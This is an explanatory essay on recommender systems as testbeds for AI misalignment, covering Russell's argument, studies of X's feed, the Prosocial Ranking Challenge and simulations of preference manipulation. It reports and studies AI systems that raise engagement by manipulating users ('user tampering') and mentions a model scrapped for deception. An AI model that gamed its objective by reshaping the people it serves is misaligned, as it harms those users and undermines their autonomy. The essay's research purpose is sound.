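# Recommender systems as testbeds for studying AI misalignment

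## What recommenders optimize, and why Russell calls them misaligned

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks a few items for a user from a very large number. Recommenders fill social media feeds and choose the next song or video on streaming services and the products on an online shop's front page. Unlike search engines, they don't need a query, so they can show people things they wouldn't know to search for. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) point out in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that people cannot search for a news event they have not yet heard of.

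Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, holds that recommenders are an early case of misalignment, a gap between what an AI system optimizes and what the people it should serve want. Other researchers therefore propose using recommenders as a testbed, an existing system on which to try out and measure ideas about the harder, later problem of controlling far more capable AI.

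### How a recommender works

A large platform may hold millions of items, far too many to examine closely each time someone opens an app. A typical recommender therefore begins by gathering candidates, perhaps some hundreds of them: posts from accounts the user follows, items similar to earlier choices, items that people with a similar history liked. This last method, collaborative filtering, goes back to the 1990s and survives in the familiar "people who liked this also liked that". The system then predicts how this particular user would respond to each candidate, and combines the predictions into a score, for instance

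score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × (expected viewing time),

where P stands for probability and the platform chooses the weights w. The items with the highest scores go to the top of the screen. Finally the system records what the user does with them, and the record becomes training data for the next round of predictions.

Platforms measure clicks, replies, shares and time spent, collectively known as engagement. Digital Journal's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026), an explainer by the news agency AFP, still describes the feeds of TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube as driven by algorithms that predict what a user will engage with. Engagement is a proxy, a measurable quantity that designers optimize in place of the real goal. It stands in for the value of the content to users and for the company's income. It is not always a good proxy for income, since a subscription service depends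 on keeping its subscribers, and Stray and colleagues observe that current designs struggle with such long-term outcomes. A recommender can thus serve its owner tolerably and its users badly, or the reverse. When Russell calls recommenders misaligned, he means misaligned with what users want and, more broadly, with the interests of the societies they live in.

How far ahead the training looks also matters. A myopic recommender learns to maximize only the user's next response. A long-horizon recommender learns to maximize engagement summed over many future steps, usually by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward, and comes to favour the actions that brought more of it. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the engagement at successive steps, the myopic system maximizes the expected value of r₁ alone, and the long-horizon system that of

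r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later engagement counts.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a user with mixed tastes clicks on half of the best-chosen items. Showing this user ten duller items, with a click rate of 40%, would leave the user with one settled taste and a click rate of 90% from then on. Over a hundred items, a myopic recommender, which always offers the best next item, gets 50 clicks. A long-horizon recommender (with γ close to 1) uses the first ten items to change the user, and gets 4 clicks from those and 81 from the remaining ninety, or 85 in all. Russell's argument depends on the possibility that a recommender can get more clicks by changing the user.

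### The argument in *Human Compatible*

In *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers on controlling AI, Russell considers an algorithm designed to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item. He argues that changing users' preferences to make them more predictable serves this objective better than presenting items they already like to click on, because the algorithm can then supply items they are likely to click on. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on. The algorithm therefore learns to modify its environment, in this case the user's mind, to increase its reward. Russell blames this process for a revival of fascism and thinks it could also bring about the end of NATO and the EU.

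The paragraph claims that the system's objective is wrong, that the system gains by changing the user, and that this has already damaged politics. Some of these claims could be true even if others are false.

Clicks are the wrong objective almost as a matter of logic. A click doesn't measure the worth of the item clicked, and a strong enough optimizer will find items that attract clicks out of proportion to their worth. getAbstract's *Human Compatible AI* summarizes an interview in which Russell gives the example of clickbait, where people tap on the headline and then dislike what they get. Measurements are needed to determine how wide the gap is on a real platform. For example, researchers at Stanford University (2026) found that the "For You" feed on X was more likely to show posts that conflicted with users' stated values than posts that matched them.

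The claim that the system gains by changing the user holds under three conditions: the objective counts future clicks, the items shown can alter the user, and the altered user clicks more. A policy that alters the user then scores higher than one that leaves the user alone, and a good enough optimizer will find it without anyone having intended this. But whether each condition holds is an empirical question. Myopic training doesn't meet the first, because it gives no credit for later clicks that result from changing the user, though a myopic recommender may still change people. Predictability alone doesn't raise the score either, since a user who ignores everything is perfectly predictable. The system benefits when it can reliably find something the user will click, and a passion for sourdough would serve that purpose as well as a passion for the far right. Russell's conclusion about politics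 therefore also depends on the claim that extreme views make people easier to predict, which needs its own evidence.

Reports about YouTube seemed at the time to supply evidence that recommenders learn to change users' preferences. According to Quanta Magazine, one researcher who had watched footage of Donald Trump's rallies found the site offering her white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial, and videos about jogging similarly led to videos about ultramarathons. This is evidence of what the system offered one viewer, but it does not establish that anyone's preferences changed, let alone that the algorithm had learned to benefit from changing them.

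Whether recommenders damage politics is an empirical question, and they could do so even if Russell were wrong about manipulation. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes a simpler mechanism. Users favour items near the top of a ranking and content from like-minded people, and those with more extreme views engage more actively. The ranking then promotes whatever attracts clicks. This mechanism doesn't require a system that plans for changes in its users. Extreme users matter here because they are more active, whereas in Russell's account they matter because they are easier to predict. Recommenders may also change the people who post. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* describes American politicians who learned to be less civil because uncivil posts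 drew more attention, and attributes such effects to the platform's design and its users' behaviour together. A rise in polarization after the arrival of recommenders would fit any of these explanations.

### What Russell has said since

Russell has repeated the claim often, with varying confidence. In his 2021 BBC Reith Lectures, as Computing's *Social media* reported, he called social media algorithms more successful than any dictator in history at changing what people take in. His later essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* is as firm as the book on manipulation, saying that algorithms that pursue clicks over the long term "will" learn to make people more predictable. It is much milder on politics, saying that the effect "may be contributing" to polarization and extremism in many countries, where the book mentioned the end of NATO. In a written statement to the US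 Senate, made after his July 2023 testimony, Russell extended the manipulation claim from people's preferences to their personalities, but listed the threat to democracy under disinformation instead.

Russell's reported remarks from 2026 concern AI in general. In January he answered questions for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, and Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026) reports that he does not propose to program a single set of values into machines. In October, after OpenAI had scrapped a model over test results that showed deception, he spoke to The Information for *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. A Ukrainian account of that interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), reports that he regrets introducing the word "alignment" in 2014 because it leads people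 to imagine a machine that knows exactly what they want, which he considers unattainable. He does not discuss recommenders in either account, so he neither repeats nor retracts his 2019 claim about them, but he does repeat the diagnosis that led to it.

### Fixed objectives and the proposed remedy

Russell uses the term "standard model" for the usual way of building AI, in which people specify an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. This works in chess, or for a laboratory robot that can do little more than roll to the lift, because the designer can foresee most of what might happen. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) sees very little chance of specifying an objective completely and correctly outside such settings. King Midas's wish that everything he touched would turn to gold, for example, was clearly stated but left him unable to eat. The problem gets worse as machines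 become more capable, because they find more ways to achieve the objective as written and may act in advance to stop anyone from interfering.

getAbstract reports Russell's version of the mathematical result behind this, that hard optimization of an incomplete objective pushes the omitted variables to extreme values. Suppose that a user's anger raises engagement slightly and the objective has no term for anger. Then more anger always brings a small gain with no penalty, and the best policy keeps producing it until something else sets a limit. The result holds only if the omitted variable is linked to the objective and the system can change that variable. Otherwise, the variable may not change.

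Russell's remedy is to replace the fixed objective with a machine whose only aim is to realize human preferences. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are and treats human behaviour as its ultimate source of information about them. The off-switch game, a formal model, shows why this uncertainty is useful. Quanta Magazine illustrates it with a robot deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room for a woman named Harriet. The robot puts the room's value to her somewhere between −40 and +60. If all values in that range are equally likely, booking at once is worth 10 on average, while doing nothing is worth 0. The robot can also ask Harriet first and let her veto the booking. She vetoes the 40% of cases in which she would lose, and the other 60% bring her 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. An uncertain robot therefore has a reason to let Harriet control the off switch.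 That reason disappears once the robot is certain of her answer, and weakens if she is prone to veto things she would have liked.

Under this plan, a recommender would treat a click as possibly misleading evidence of what the user wants, whereas today's systems treat it as the goal. This would partly fix the problem of the wrong objective. It would do much less to remove the incentive to change the user, because a machine that aims to satisfy preferences could also succeed by making them easier to satisfy. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists this difficulty among the open problems, and he has suggested that machines might learn people's "meta-preferences", their views about which ways of changing their preferences are acceptable.

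### The testbed argument

Russell uses recommenders chiefly as a warning. The case for using them as a testbed needs more steps:

1. Recommenders optimize a proxy, chiefly engagement, for what their users value.
2. Optimizing the proxy can act on the users, so that a system may gain by changing them.
3. More capable AI systems may fail in the same ways.
4. So studying recommenders now yields usable lessons about those systems.

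The conclusion follows only if the systems fail for the same reasons. If they merely fail in similar ways, a repair that works on one would teach little about the other. Supporters can answer that some repairs are general. *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, an essay that recommends the field to people deciding where their effort would do the most good, suggests projects such as better methods of learning from high-quality human feedback and interfaces that let users convey more of what they want, neither of which is specific to recommenders.

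Much of the research comes from people connected with the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, which Russell founded at Berkeley. Micah Carroll, who worked with the centre as a doctoral student, studies how recommenders shift their users' preferences. The Post Millennial's *AI chatbots may prioritize engagement over user safety says researchers* reported that he has since led a study of the risks of chatbots. Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the centre, works on building recommenders that serve human values. He and his co-authors, several of them from Meta, Google and Spotify, ask what a platform should optimize instead of engagement, a question that critics of engagement tend to leave open. They point out that instructing a recommender not to promote false news doesn't specify which true stories it should show.

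## How engagement departs from what people value, and attempts to correct it

### Weights in the ranking score

The weights a platform puts on predicted actions can determine which of two posts a user sees first. Suppose a hypothetical platform gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it, and a 4% chance of liking post B and a 5% chance of replying to it. Post A scores 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20 and post B scores 0.04 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.54, so the platform shows B first.

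Now suppose the platform asks some users whether a post was worth their time, trains a model to predict the answer on a scale from 0 to 1, and adds the prediction to the score with weight 1. If the model predicts 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, the totals become 0.90 and 0.84, so A now ranks above B. Any weight above 0.85 would reverse the order. The platform could also reverse it without a survey by cutting the weight of a reply below 1.5. Click data can't settle which weights are right, because the weights express how much the company values a reply compared with a like or a satisfied user.

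### What X's feed amplifies

The example assumes that replies are a poor guide to what people value. The Stanford finding about X's "For You" feed, mentioned earlier, is relevant to this assumption. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) reported it in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 and measured how important 19 basic values, including caring, achievement, tradition and pleasure, were to each person. The list comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory researchers have tested in many cultures.

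A browser extension collected two feeds from each participant. The "Following" feed held posts from accounts the person followed, and the "For You" feed showed which of those posts X's algorithm had amplified. A language model rated the values that each post expressed. The researchers estimated how much each value raised or lowered a post's chance of being amplified, then compared each person's ranking of the 19 values with the ranking in the feeds, using a correlation that runs from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same order).

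Participants' values correlated moderately with those in posts from the accounts they followed (0.30 on average), but negatively with the values X's algorithm amplified (−0.15). The second correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, though the Republican figure was slightly positive in a replication. X tended to amplify posts about tradition, rules and security, and to demote posts about caring and concern for others. Supporters of both parties thought the algorithm fitted their values better than it did.

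Epstein and colleagues looked for an explanation in what participants did over the next 24 hours. Likes and reposts went mostly to posts that matched people's values, but replies had almost no correlation with personal values (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. People may reply to posts that annoy them, and the system may then show them more such posts, which attract more replies. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) overstates the finding when it describes users as more likely to engage with content they disagree with, since likes and reposts showed the opposite.

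This explanation is plausible but untested. The study is observational, and its engagement data cover 961 actions by 149 people, which implies only about 65 replies. The comparison also seems to use the same amplification estimates for everyone, so it shows whether what X amplifies in general suits a person, not what it amplifies for that person. It covers posts from accounts people follow, but not the posts from other accounts that X adds to their feeds. Finally, a person who values caring may still have good reasons to read about crime.

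X has also changed since 2024. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, who confirmed that predicting replies had been the largest source of "ragebait". According to Bier, X increased the weight on that one prediction 15-fold for posts by friends in July 2026, and this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

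An earlier audit, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), asked users about the posts directly and compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological feed. The engagement ranking amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users also felt angry or sad when they viewed the political posts Twitter recommended. These findings give some support to the first step of the testbed argument, that engagement is a flawed proxy, without relying on a theory of basic values.

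### Ranking by stated values

If engagement is the wrong input, a platform could rank by what users say they value. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) built such a ranker for X. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on each of Schwartz's 19 values. The post's overall score is again a weighted sum, but the user chooses the weight for each value, between −1 and 1.

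In the first experiment, 141 people saw two versions of their own feed side by side, one in X's order and the other ranked by a value they held strongly. They correctly identified which feed contained more of that value in 76% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Participants recognized "preservation of nature" 90% of the time, but "interpersonal conformity", which means not upsetting other people, only 47% of the time.

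In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who moved a single slider later recognized their feed in 73% of trials, and those who moved several in about 62%. The order of the value-ranked feeds barely correlated with X's order (rank correlation 0.06). Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because sorting posts by almost any unrelated criterion would also give a correlation near zero.

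The experiments show that a ranker can use people's stated values to produce a feed they recognize as theirs. Each participant used the feed in a single session, so nobody knows whether people would keep using such a feed or be better off with it. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds which only echo a person's values would be "a very scary and dark reality".

### Aligned with whom, and measured how

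One objection is that a feed like X's isn't misaligned, because it serves its owner's profit, as a company's product is expected to. On this view, calling it an alignment failure confuses a conflict of interest with a technical fault. If a company gets exactly the feed it wants, researchers who use that feed as a testbed can learn little about systems that don't do what their designers intended, though perhaps something about what companies will do with AI.

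The objection is partly right, which is why it is important to specify each time whose wants are meant. But it assumes that owners get what they want. According to Bier, X's reply prediction was producing ragebait that the company itself decided to reduce. *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* also gives an economic reason for doubt. If recommenders that serve users well would be profitable, their absence needs explaining. The essay argues that they are hard to build, and that no single company would capture enough of the benefit to pay for the research. If so, the users' problem is partly technical.

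The second objection, which is harder to answer, came from a commenter on the same essay who works on Netflix's recommender and asked how anyone could measure alignment. The essay defines an aligned recommender as one that optimizes more for what users would want if they had more information and more time to deliberate. Nobody can observe what users would want under those conditions. The available proxies are ratings, survey answers, stated values and whether people come back, and each has its own faults. For example, people may describe themselves in surveys as they would like to be, and subscribers may stay out of habit.

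When several imperfect measures disagree with engagement in the same direction, as stated values and users' reported feelings do on X, engagement is probably missing something people value. But these measures don't provide a single number that a platform could safely maximize instead.

### From satisfaction surveys to values engineering

Platforms had tried to broaden their metrics well before these studies. In a 2020 article, *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, Jonathan Stray describes two cases. YouTube began to use measures of user satisfaction alongside watch time around 2015. Facebook adopted well-being metrics in 2017 and then favoured posts likely to start conversations between friends and family, on the theory that talking to people does more for well-being than passive scrolling.

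These cases show that a large company can change what it optimizes, but not that users became better off. Facebook's choice also illustrates how one proxy tends to replace another, since a post that starts a conversation may just as easily start a quarrel. Epstein and colleagues later found that replies were the form of engagement least in line with people's values.

Stray generalized from such cases in a 2021 paper, *What Are You Optimizing For?*. His coauthors included Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon, who wrote the cause-area essay. They called what platforms were already doing "values engineering". A company picks a problem, such as clickbait, pays people to label examples of it, trains a classifier on the labels and adds the classifier's output to the ranking score. This often works, but it handles one problem at a time, and the people affected seldom have a say.

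The paper therefore proposed four directions drawn from research on AI alignment. The first is to develop useful measures of alignment, which is the Netflix commenter's problem. The second is participation, in which users and other affected people help design and run the system. The third is interactive value learning, in which the recommender asks users what they want instead of mostly inferring it from their behaviour, as it does today. The sliders of Jahanbakhsh and colleagues are a modest attempt at this. The fourth is to rely on judgments people make after they have had time to learn and think, rather than on snap reactions.

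### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray later led the first experiment to compare several alternative rankings directly on several platforms. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 American users to one of five new rankers or to a control group. Three of the rankers came from a competition with academic judges, and the researchers chose the other two. A browser extension intercepted the top posts on Facebook, Reddit and X, sent them to the researchers' server and displayed what the server returned. The control group's posts also went through the server but came back unchanged, so that everyone had the same delay. The experiment ran for six months from September 2024, through a US presidential election.

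The main target was affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. The table gives each ranker's effect on polarization and on an index of user experience, in standard deviations. The index covers, for instance, whether people had learned something useful or seen something that affected them negatively. A minus sign means less polarization in the first column of numbers and a worse experience in the second, and an asterisk marks p < 0.05.

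| Ranker | What it did | Polarization | User experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing, for example, compassion or curiosity | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and moved down insults, outrage and similar content | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* |
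| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable and politically varied news sources | −0.044* | −0.068* |

Across all five rankers, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On a thermometer scale from 0 to 100, the gap between the parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees from an average of 40. Stray and colleagues compare this with the gap's long-run growth in the United States of 0.6 degrees a year, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of growth. But the thermometer result on its own is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

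Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Participants spent only a few minutes a day on each site on their computers, so the increase on X was roughly 10%. This casts some doubt on the idea that X's feed is at least well aligned with its owner's interests. If X wants more of its users' time, its own feed did worse than one that outside researchers designed to be less divisive. Stray says he does not know why the platforms differed.

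Well-being, support for political violence, empathy for the other side and knowledge of the news did not change. Even Add News, which was meant to inform people, did not make them better at telling true headlines from false ones. Users reported a slightly worse experience.

#### Ten outcomes and no correction

The more outcomes an experiment tests, the more likely at least one will look significant by chance. With ten independent outcomes and no real effects, the chance of at least one result with p < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), the public registration of the plan, lists ten primary outcomes and mentions no correction for multiple comparisons. The published results don't report one either.

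A rough Bonferroni correction, calculated from the published figures, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.005. The fall in polarization does not meet this threshold (estimate 0.027, standard error 0.012, p ≈ 0.02), but the decline in user experience does (estimate 0.038, standard error 0.012, p ≈ 0.002). Beknazar-Yuzbashev defined the main measure of time as the sum over all three platforms. That sum fell by 11 seconds a day, which is not significant at the 5% level.

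Bonferroni's method is strict, and there are reasons not to dismiss the result on polarization. Four of the five rankers were meant to reduce polarization, the researchers had planned in advance to pool them, and all five estimates are in the same direction. But all five rankers were compared with the same control group, so an unusual control group would shift all the estimates together. The effect also drops to 0.015 and is no longer significant when the analysis excludes everyone who used X at the start.

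#### Other experiments on feeds

Two experiments outside the Challenge provide better support. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move polarizing posts down the feed on X, and after ten days the gap between the parties was 2.1 degrees smaller. In an experiment by Ro'ee Levy, people subscribed on Facebook to news outlets from the other side, which reduced the gap by about 1 degree. The three results are close enough to suggest a small but real effect.

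The studies that Meta and academic researchers ran around the 2020 US election found no effect on polarization from chronological feeds, removing reshared posts, or showing people less from like-minded sources. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) likewise found no change in affective polarization when they switched X users between the algorithmic and the chronological feed. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's own account, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, says the likeliest explanation is that these studies tested different changes from the Challenge's. A feed with more posts from the other party may contain more insults from that party, whereas the Challenge's rankers selected posts for their tone or their appeal to both sides. The null results also count against a simple version of Russell's claim about politics, because if engagement ranking were a powerful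 cause of polarization, turning it off for some months should have made a visible difference. They don't rule out slower effects, or effects on politicians and journalists that no experiment on individual users can detect.

In an earlier field experiment, George Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Mateusz Stalinski and others showed that toxic content increases engagement. In the Challenge, however, the ranker that moved toxic posts down increased time on X by almost half a minute a day. It had no measurable effect on mental health, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as small as the one on polarization.

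#### A social gain and the users' experience

Add News reduced polarization the most, but it also worsened users' experience the most. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news lowers people's mood, and that some rankers may have removed posts users valued. According to the project's account, the team also never ran a proper round of user testing. Stray and his co-authors had identified this weakness in values engineering five years earlier.

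The trade-off may be avoidable. The ranker that moved bridging posts up and toxic posts down reduced polarization almost as much as Add News, without a significant loss in user experience, although the experiment was too small to tell the rankers apart reliably. But where reducing polarization does conflict with giving users a good experience, better measurement won't resolve the conflict. Add News brought feeds closer to a goal that researchers had chosen for society and further from what users reported as a good experience, so whether it made the feeds more aligned depends on whose preferences count.

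Members of the team are now building open-source rankers for Bluesky, a social network whose users can pick their own feed algorithm. This would let people decide whether they want a feed that is less divisive but slightly less pleasant. Those who choose it will probably differ from people randomly assigned to it, so the effect on polarization could be smaller or larger than in the Challenge.

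## How a recommender can gain by changing its users

A recommender can get more clicks by changing a user, even over just three steps. Suppose it can first show item A or item B. The user clicks on A with probability 0.5, and seeing it changes nothing. The user clicks on B with probability only 0.4, but seeing it raises the probability of each later click to 0.8. A myopic recommender shows item A. Over three steps, however, A yields 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 expected clicks, while starting with B yields 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.0. If the steps go on indefinitely, B is the better start for any discount factor γ above 0.25, so even a long-horizon recommender that heavily discounts future clicks can do better by starting with B.

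*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that a change in the training procedure can lead a system to improve its score by changing its users, even if the scoring rule stays the same. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) introduced the term "user tampering" for manipulating users' opinions to increase later engagement, and showed that a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learns to do this in a simulation.

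### Predicting how users will change

To avoid such gains, a platform would have to know, before releasing a new recommender, how it would change people. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell et al., 2022) proposes a way to predict these changes and penalize them.

In one model, a user's preferences at time t are a list of numbers, the vector uₜ, and each item is a vector xₜ of the same length. Engagement is the product uₜ·xₜ, which multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. If the two entries stand for sport and politics, a user with preferences (0.8, 0.6) has an engagement of 0.8 with a pure sports item (1, 0) and 0.6 with a pure politics item (0, 1).

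Platforms can't observe preferences, only choices. The method therefore assumes a rule that connects the two:

P(user chooses x) ∝ (share of x in the feed) × exp(β uₜ·x),

where β says how consistently the user picks what he or she likes best. This is a strong assumption, but without something like it many different preferences would explain the same clicks.

A neural network then takes the record of what each user saw and chose, and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. The choice rule turns this into a prediction of the next choice, and training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the choices users made. To predict well, the network has to learn how feeds change preferences without a built-in theory of how this happens.

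To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the network estimates a user's preferences, the new recommender picks a feed, and the simulation draws the user's choice from that feed. The feed and the choice join the user's history, and the cycle repeats. Averaging many runs gives the expected change in preferences under a recommender that no real person has used.

### Safe shifts and the penalty

Carroll and colleagues choose some "safe shifts", changes in preferences that they trust not to be harmful, and measure how far other predicted changes depart from them. This lets them evaluate a predicted change without defining what makes a change bad. They use two baselines. One is the user's initial preferences, so any change is treated as suspect. The other is "natural preference shifts", meaning how the same user's preferences would have changed with a recommender that shows random items.

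The distance from a baseline compares two valuations of the items the user chose:

D = Σₜ E[uₜ·xₜ − uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ·xₜ].

If a political video is worth 0.9 to a user now but would have been worth 0.1 under the baseline preferences, it adds 0.8 to the distance. The penalized objective is engagement minus a multiple of each distance. This is equivalent to a weighted sum of the same items' value under the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences a random feed would have produced. In the experiments, all three had equal weight.

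### Results of the simulation

The network's dataset contained 10,000 simulated histories of ten steps each, a quarter of them held out for checking. The table shows the scores of four recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, so errors in the network's model of the users did not affect the results. Each score is the total over a run, averaged over 1,000 runs.

| Recommender | Engagement (current preferences) | By initial preferences | By random-feed preferences | Sum |
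|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one. But the items its users ended up choosing had no value when judged by their initial preferences, and negative value when judged by the preferences they would have developed with a random feed. Its total across the three measures was therefore lower than the myopic recommender's. The myopic recommender shifted users' preferences in the same direction, but by less.

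The penalized long-horizon recommender has the highest sum because it was trained to maximize that sum. Its engagement, however, is 30% lower than the unpenalized version's, and lower even than the ordinary myopic recommender's. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but it would matter to a company that depends on engagement. The penalized myopic recommender looks like a better compromise, because it beat the ordinary myopic one in every column. But it doesn't plan ahead to avoid the penalty, and the researchers describe its behaviour as somewhat arbitrary.

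On a real platform, nobody knows the true rules by which preferences change, so the researchers also trained long-horizon recommenders on the network's imitation of the users and then tested them on the "true" simulated users. The unpenalized system scored 6.40 on engagement, compared with 5.48 for the penalized system, but only 3.36 on the sum, compared with 15.52, so the penalty still worked. However, the network estimated the unpenalized system's sum at 7.17, more than twice the true value. Its estimates still ranked the two systems correctly, but a designer who relied on them would have badly underestimated the harm.

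### What the simulation assumes

The simulated users follow a model adapted from economics, in which people drift towards preferences that their feed makes convenient. Real people's preferences also change because of what they learn about the world, and the method might need far more data to capture these changes.

The researchers also built the environment so that the recommender would gain by manipulating users. Preferences are directions on a circle, and users start at around 130 degrees. Those who drift to 80 degrees choose erratically (β = 1), while those who move to 270 degrees choose consistently (β = 4). Given two equally common items, one matching their taste exactly and the other at right angles to it, the erratic users pick the match about 2.7 times as often as the other item, and the consistent users about 55 times as often. A random feed lets most users drift towards 80 degrees,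 and the long-horizon recommender drives them to 270. This shows that an optimizer can find such a gain where one exists, but it can't show that one exists with real users.

The training data also made the task easier. In half of the histories, the recommender showed an unfiltered mix of all content 80% of the time, which is close to the random baseline the network had to predict. Real platforms have little reason to collect such data.

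A random feed is also a questionable picture of "natural" change, because it is still a feed, and an odd one. In a later paper, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask whether the absence of a recommender should mean a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's, or no platform at all. They also ask what follows if people would have become more polarized without the system. A recommender that kept them moderate would then count as departing from the safe path.

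### Would a real recommender do this?

In a talk at Cambridge, *User Manipulation in Recommender Systems*, Carroll (2023) asked whether recommendations are enough to manipulate people, and whether real systems will act on their incentive to do so. Field experiments partly answer the first question. They show that changing a feed can shift attitudes slightly, but researchers chose the direction in those experiments.

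The economist Zach Freitas-Groff doubts that recommenders are doing this now. He accepts Russell's claim that a sophisticated enough system would change its users for gain. But making people more predictable is hard, so he expects any benefit to be indistinguishable from noise, and small compared with the benefit of showing people what they already like. He also points out that introducing someone to a new YouTube channel can raise later clicks without changing what that person wants.

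Noise is the weaker part of this objection. Suppose item B raised the later click rate from 50% to only 50.1%. Detecting the difference at two standard errors would take about two million independent observations with B and two million without it, which a large platform can collect quickly. Scale helps much less if what works differs from person to person.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish between an incentive that exists, because a behaviour would raise a system's score, and one that the system pursues. A system may not pursue an incentive because it lacks capacity or data, or because other gains are larger. In their toy model of a news site, a training method that favoured long-term gains caused extra change in users only once the recommender predicted clicks with more than 60% accuracy. With weaker recommenders, the method caused less change than ordinary training did. This fits the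 idea that systems learn the easiest ways to raise their score first, and it suggests that the problem could grow as recommenders improve.

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated how a recommender might pursue this incentive. Their system showed each user 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The simulated users hardened in their existing views when they saw posts from the other side. With left-wing users, the system spent roughly the first quarter of the run finding out their leanings. It then showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked, and later got more clicks by showing them left-wing posts, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users and did not use the strategy on centrists. As in the 2022 simulation, the designers had built in the opportunity to gain by changing users.

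Under their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if it would have learned to make different recommendations in a world where recommendations can't affect preferences. Researchers can simulate that world but can't create it on YouTube, which is one reason nobody has settled whether a real platform exploits user tampering. Outsiders also rarely get access to the models, and, as Carroll and colleagues note in the 2023 paper, a company that found manipulation in its own product would have good reason to keep quiet.

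### How far ahead platforms optimize

It is easier to find out whether platforms train their recommenders to value later engagement at all. *Impatient Bandits* reported in 2025 that companies still commonly train recommenders to predict the chance of a brief engagement and show whatever scores highest. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (2025) calls long-term optimization the "next frontier" for the industry, which implies that it was not yet the norm.

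Platforms that use reinforcement learning often optimize over a short horizon. The best-documented case is YouTube. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), its system counted rewards over four to ten hours, only nominated candidates for another system to rank, and raised watch time by less than 1%. *RecoMind* (2025) optimizes within a single session. In a test on 40 million users of a video platform, it produced 15.8% more views of at least ten seconds than a system that optimized one step ahead.

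Some companies optimize for longer-term outcomes. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a recommender, used in several parts of Spotify's app, that combines the chance of a first listen with a forecast of how strong a listening habit will follow. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that the Chinese video company Kuaishou tested reinforcement learning to optimize the lifelong value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator. Revenue on its live-streaming feed rose by 38.6%. On its short-video feed, weekly retention rose by 0.021%. The company could detect such a small effect because its platform is large and a fifth of its users took part.

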